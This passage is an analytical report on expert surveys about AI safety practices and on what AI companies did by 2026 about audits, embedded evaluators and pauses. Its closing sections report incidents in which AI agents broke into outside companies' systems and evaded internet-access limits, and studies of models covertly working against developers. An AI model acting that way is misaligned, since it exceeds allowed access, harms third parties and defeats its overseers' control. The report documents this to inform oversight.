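Three measures stood out. For each one, the table shows the lowest and highest share of experts in any risk area who agreed that it would be effective.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62% | 87% |

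Risk assessments and outside audits stayed near the top when the researchers changed the question and brought in experts from other fields. Incident reporting, which 49 of 51 respondents had supported in 2023, came first. The later percentages are lower than the 98% in the GovAI survey, but the questions and respondents were different, so the gap doesn't show that experts had lost confidence in audits.

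Support for audits varied by 25 percentage points between risk areas. A single question about whether labs should commission audits could not have revealed this difference. One plausible reason for the variation is that some harms are easier to test for in advance. An auditor can check whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but the model's effect on an election depends on what millions of people do with it.

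Experts' ratings of feasibility differed much less between measures, because at least 91% considered each one technically feasible. Technical feasibility is a low bar, since a company may be able to give an auditor access to a model and still refuse because of the cost or the delay.

The same three measures appeared most often in the experts' preferred combinations, each with more than 40% of respondents choosing it. This is the best evidence so far that experts who support audits and risk assessments aren't just approving everything on a list.

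### Doubts about audits

Respondents who favoured audits still pointed out in written comments that auditors had no standard methods and might be biased, that audits could be a burden, and that tests before release could not reveal every problem.

*Audit Cards* (2025) reports interviews with people who work on evaluations, which help explain the first two concerns. Interviewees said people judged evaluators mostly informally, by their reputation and earlier work. Many evaluation reports left out how the company had selected the evaluators or how the evaluators had trained, sometimes for lack of time and sometimes because the evaluators thought the technical details were enough to show the quality of their work. Several interviewees also wanted guidance on how long an audit should take. Without it, one auditor might spend two days on a model and another two months, and a reader might give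 both verdicts the same weight.

Access to companies' models was also voluntary, according to the interviewees. Stricter professional standards would therefore not stop a company from avoiding auditors whose findings it dislikes.

An expert's view of how well audits work also depends on what they count as an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines one as a rigorous outside evaluation of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, together with verification of the developer's safety and security claims. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information, far more than a short series of tests through a customer interface provides.

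The limits of testing before release are harder to fix, because even an excellent auditor can't test uses that nobody has thought of yet. This is a good reason to combine audits, which can prevent harms the auditor foresees, with incident reporting. A report comes too late for the first victims, but it can help other companies avoid a repeat.

### Three questions about the same practice

Experts' answers about whether labs should do something reflect their values as well as their predictions. An expert might want a company to warn people a model will harm because they have a right to know, even if the warning would not protect them. A question about effectiveness would miss this support. Such a question can also make a measure look more popular than it is. Someone might expect a ban on all powerful models to reduce cyberattacks and still oppose it because society would give up too much.

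Questions about effectiveness are more useful for deciding which measure to use against which risk. They also prompt an expert who likes audits in principle to consider how an audit would prevent, say, discrimination in hiring. But experts can still rate every measure as effective, just as the GovAI respondents could agree with all 50 statements.

Choosing a combination of measures comes closer to setting priorities, because the value of each measure depends on the others chosen. Suppose audits and red teaming mostly find the same flaws. An expert who rates both highly but can choose only two measures might pick audits and incident reporting, since reports could reveal problems that the other two missed. A measure can therefore score low on this question because it overlaps with another, even if most experts think it works.

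The answers to all three questions are opinions. To find out whether audits reduce harm, researchers would need to compare outcomes for similar models with and without audits.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a much larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries to rank risks. The experts worked in academia, industry, government and civil society. They included staff from the UK and South Korean AI safety institutes and risk specialists from financial firms, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. No respondent to the GovAI survey reported working in government.

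The panel judged 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They estimated how severe the harm would be over the next five years, who was most vulnerable to it, and who was responsible for addressing it.

The researchers used the Delphi technique, which Koessler and Schuett had recommended to AI companies, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

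A single poll can't show whether respondents really disagree or have misunderstood the question. If there had been a second round, the GovAI respondents who were unsure what enterprise risk management meant could have read other people's explanations and answered again. Anonymity also makes it easier for respondents to change their minds, or to keep disagreeing with a famous colleague.

Repeated rounds also have drawbacks. People may move towards the majority because they assume it knows better, and those who disagree may lose patience and leave. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers also filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but made it easy to keep a rating without reconsidering it.

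### What counted as consensus

Saeri and colleagues counted the panel as having reached consensus on a vulnerability or responsibility rating if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median (the middle answer) on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched it exactly. They based this rule on published reviews of how to define consensus. Setting such a rule before seeing the answers prevents researchers from choosing a definition that makes their panel look united.

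The GovAI researchers had no such rule, but the Delphi rule can be applied to their results. Risk assessment before deployment would pass easily, because 47 of 51 people gave the median answer, "strongly agree", and three more were one point away. Pausing when dangerous capabilities appear would also pass, with 38 people at the median and nine one point below it. Treating a significant update like a new model would fail, although 41 of the 51 respondents agreed with it. Only 18 chose the median answer, "somewhat agree", while 23 strongly agreed and seven disagreed. The rule requires people to hold nearly the same view, so a practice that most of them support can still fail.

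In the Delphi study, agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule may explain some of this. When the median is at the top of the scale, at least half the experts chose the top answer, so the 60% condition is already close to being met. However, only two answers lie within one point of a top median, compared with three for a middle one.

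### Who should act

For nearly all 24 risks, the panel gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. It reached consensus on these ratings for most risks, especially those involving misuse and the safety of the systems themselves. Users and the public were usually the most vulnerable, but the experts held them at most moderately responsible. One expert argued that these groups lack the power to reduce the risks, and that blaming them could make the harm worse.

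This supports addressing the 2023 lists to developers, but not any particular practice on them. Saeri and colleagues used a single rating to cover how far an actor should take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. An expert could give a company the highest rating because its models cause the problem, without believing that an outside audit would solve it.

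The panel gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high ratings, but in 2023 notifying a state actor before deployment was among the less popular practices. These results are compatible because a person can want strong public regulation without wanting a company to notify an unspecified "state actor" before each release. Still, a regulator with primary responsibility for a risk needs information about the models that create it, so respondents who saw governments as mainly responsible would have had a strong reason to support some form of notification.

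### Estimates with and without safeguards

The researchers had the experts estimate each risk twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and then assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. This was the closest they came to asking which mitigations work. The table gives the average estimated probability of a catastrophe within five years.

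| Risk | As before | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thought that affordable measures could nearly halve the risk from dangerous capabilities and more than halve the risk from companies or states racing each other. Even with these measures, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. But the researchers deliberately kept the description of the measures short, so one expert may have imagined audits and another strict liability laws. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement the panel would credit to testing before release.

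These probabilities call for some caution. Under the panel's definition, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so two experts who both answered 20% may have been thinking of very different events. Saeri and colleagues also warned that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried.

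The experts agreed much less when each had to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th by severity. The researchers suggested that people may have picked risks that were prominent in their minds, or that mattered for reasons the severity scale left out. Experts could also choose risks outside their own field, which they had not rated.

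A list of safety practices might produce a similar spread if experts could keep only three of them.

### Gaps in who has been asked

Even the Delphi panel, which drew on 37 countries, was mostly Western, with 79% of its members from Europe or North America. It also overlapped with the groups behind the earlier work. Many of the paper's co-authors served on the panel, and the co-authors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the Cambridge review of company policies, and Madhulika Srikumar, who worked on Partnership on AI's guidance. A small overlap matters less among 272 people than among 51.

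The survey in *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) had an even narrower geographical range, with 91.4% of its 93 respondents in North America or Europe. It asked researchers in AI safety and ethics what counts as good evidence. Most published tests of AI systems use technical methods, such as fixed sets of questions or simulated users. Respondents agreed that studies with real people were valuable, but disagreed about which ones produce valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to value studies with real people less than others did.

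Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 experts, one of whom criticised the field's "obsession with a single metric". A test may produce a precise score without measuring the harm people care about. For instance, a model might refuse every harmful request in a standard test and still make a lonely user dangerously dependent on it. Two experts could both want an audit before release but disagree about whether a good score on such a test should let the model pass.

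Other surveys have asked about beliefs or research instead of company practices. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of 111 AI experts, including engineers and academics outside safety research, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That suggests the concern extends well beyond safety specialists, but someone can share it and still doubt that audits would help. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks research topics, and its four examples of promising areas include better evaluation methods and ways to detect capabilities that earlier tests missed, so even supporters of testing saw a need to improve it.

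Another way to look for agreement is to count recommendations, as MIT's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* does for 13 documents that propose ways to reduce AI risks. Testing and auditing came up 127 times, risk management 125 times, and monitoring after release 50 times. These totals show what writers recommend most often, not what they expect to work best. A document that lists ten variations on red teaming adds more to the count than one that lists a single, very effective measure. Later documents may also copy earlier ones.

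No one appears to have put the 2023 survey's 50 statements to a new group. The closest successor is the 2024 survey on thresholds, which Schuett also led. There also seems to be no comparable survey of safety engineers from industries such as aviation, or of experts in China, though one may exist that is not widely known outside its field or country. Saeri and colleagues proposed a further Delphi study on how effective and practical different mitigations are. Such a study could let safety engineers, auditors and experts from more countries explain why a measure that looks good on a list might fail in practice.

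## What companies had done about the listed practices by 2026

A company's conduct is a stricter test of agreement than its endorsement of outside audits in a survey or at a White House event, because carrying out audits takes time and money and may turn up something embarrassing. By late 2026 several groups had checked whether companies tested models before release, let outsiders examine them and were ready to pause. Much of the evidence still came from the companies themselves.

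### What the White House signatories disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used external red teams. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague commitments caused much of the disagreement. For example, it is hard to decide how much a company has to do to count as "protecting children".

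The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

The average score for red teaming was only 35%. Seven companies documented internal red teaming and eight documented external red teaming, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered all five topics in the commitment. Six companies earned no points, including Inflection, one of the July signatories. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations.

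These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to report publicly, so a company could have red-teamed every model thoroughly, never mentioned it and scored zero. Wang and colleagues thought it appropriate to judge such prominent public promises by public evidence. The scores show whether outsiders can check the promises, but they don't show that two thirds of the promised red teaming never happened. The method could also inflate scores. Watermarking had the highest average (92%), partly because companies that made no image or sound models received the points automatically.

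Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have more reason to withhold information here, since a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. But for each of the three questions on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so some disclosure is possible. The paper gives the average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference is due to Palantir, which is among the 11 companies with zero in the text but has full marks in a chart.

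Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed a company's behavior, because some of the practices predated them. OpenAI, for example, began recruiting outside experts to examine GPT-4 almost a year before it signed.

### Policies and tests before release

By December 2025, eleven companies had followed Anthropic in publishing a safety policy for frontier models, and METR compared all twelve.

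| Element | Policies that contain it (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that try to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

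Meta offered no thresholds in 2023, but by 2026 it had promised to stop developing any model that reaches the company's "critical" risk threshold if Meta cannot reduce the risk.

Policies that share an element can still differ so much in content that the same model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these avoid the gradual rise in risk that Ziosi and colleagues described. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which a reader could take to mean that a model passes if a competitor's model offers the same help. xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions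 because they are more flexible.

The companies' policies also differ in the dangers they cover. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds manipulation and misalignment, while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Only some of the policies cover self-replication, which ARC tested for in GPT-4.

METR compared companies' published policies but did not check whether staff followed them. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now impose duties in this area, so a published policy is weaker evidence of a company's own convictions than it was in 2023.

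The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring practice. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers graded the companies in six areas. The overall grades and the grades for two of those areas appear below.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
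|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

(The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, although its table gives a C.)

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all documented their evaluations. They tested versions of their models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and gave models extra tools to bring out their abilities. Dangerous capability evaluation, which ranked second in the GovAI survey, had thus become established practice at these three companies. It was far from universal, since four of the nine companies in the index received an F for risk assessment.

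The reviewers also found that none of the leading companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helped people to cause harm, which is a more direct test than asking the model questions about weapons. The companies' internal use of their models received little scrutiny as well. Only OpenAI explained how outside tests related to internal use, and it reported that the outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for a period. Treating internal use like a release was among the lowest-rated practices in the GovAI survey.

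The institute could not verify what companies told it, and acknowledged that it was hard to tell poor practice from poor transparency. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. The choice of indicators reflects a point of view, since one of the 37 is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, had answered the GovAI survey, so the index is not fully independent of that survey.

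### Outside tests up to summer 2026

By 2025, outsiders were regularly testing some of the leading models. The reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* include four on OpenAI releases between April 2025 and June 2026 and one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, all done in partnership with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that such assessments help validate the company's safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust.

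Evaluators' access to models had improved since GPT-4. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. Companies' control over publication had changed less. METR again worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, and readers cannot tell whether that approval changed the findings.

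Anthropic also let outsiders examine its reasoning about risk. For a pilot report in 2025, it gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of a February 2026 report. The review drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

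A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute nevertheless wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The point about audits is fair, because METR examined Anthropic's case about particular risks and did not audit the whole company. But "minimal external footprint" is hard to reconcile with METR's reviews. The index also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely.

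### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, where they could follow a model's development instead of testing a finished product. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same promise. At the end of the month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Under that wording, a company could satisfy the accord with a narrow evaluation and no audit.

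In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations had already set out how companies could embed evaluators credibly. They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. They also asked that each company embed several organisations, none of which belongs to the company, has other significant business with it or receives payment that depends on the findings.

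Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, did not meet these conditions. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would fund the evaluation directly, as Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled.

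Publication was the main point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text and said it only removed confidential information.

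Trade secrets are a real concern, but commercially valuable details of how a company trained a model can also be essential for judging whether the model is dangerous. An evaluator who has to leave them out may be unable to support an unwelcome conclusion.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would therefore show evaluators much more than it showed the public and let them report their conclusions. The team's six researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks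 a redaction was justified. Organisations at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need approval before they publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo would work inside the company for four months, studying whether its models might covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that they had less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling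 the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part resembled contract work, since its main audience would be OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms have changed considerably since ARC's first tests.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| ARC and GPT-4, before its release in March 2023 | Early versions, without fine-tuning | No right to tell outsiders what it found |
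| METR and GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final model, "railfree" version and raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal tools and staff, but no customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

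Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Employees also have to feel free to talk, because fear would weaken an evaluation that depends partly on interviews. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. The public evidence does not settle who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

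The scheme's size is another limit. Anthropic compared it to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams with decades of established process, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He still preferred the arrangement to having none. The comparison also fails because Anthropic's scheme is voluntary, while a bank cannot end its supervision. The reported terms for METR and Apollo cover what they may see and publish but give them no power to stop a release.

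### Readiness to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause whenever a model's capabilities outpaced the company's safety procedures. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

According to the Future of Life Institute, three other companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. All four companies are among the eight that METR had credited with conditions for halting development. METR counted policies that contain such conditions, but a condition that depends on what competitors do is much weaker than one that doesn't.

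The case for the change resembles the worry at GovAI's workshop that a less responsible company would get ahead. One of the institute's reviewers replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every company's duty to stop depends on what the others do, no company has to stop first. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. They did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

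It is also unclear who inside a company could order a halt. The index notes that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that no body at Google DeepMind clearly has the power to halt a deployment independently of executives.

Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work later that year, without waiting for competitors:

- **7 August:** OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
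- **18 August:** After its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- **31 August:** Anthropic, whose models had got into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests, reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. It gave this account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
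- **Late September:** OpenAI paused further training and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked this to an agent that had evaded limits on its internet access.

The pause of 7 August came closest to what the UK government had described in 2023. OpenAI had defined the "critical" level in advance, and its policy required safeguards during development once a model reached it. The other three pauses followed incidents. They show that a company can stop part of its work after losing control of a system, which is less demanding than stopping because a test suggests it might lose control.

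The pauses also only slightly weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop alone, because holding back a training run for a few weeks sets a company back far less than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised. METR and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face attack, but the evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, and for how long, comes mainly from the companies' own statements.
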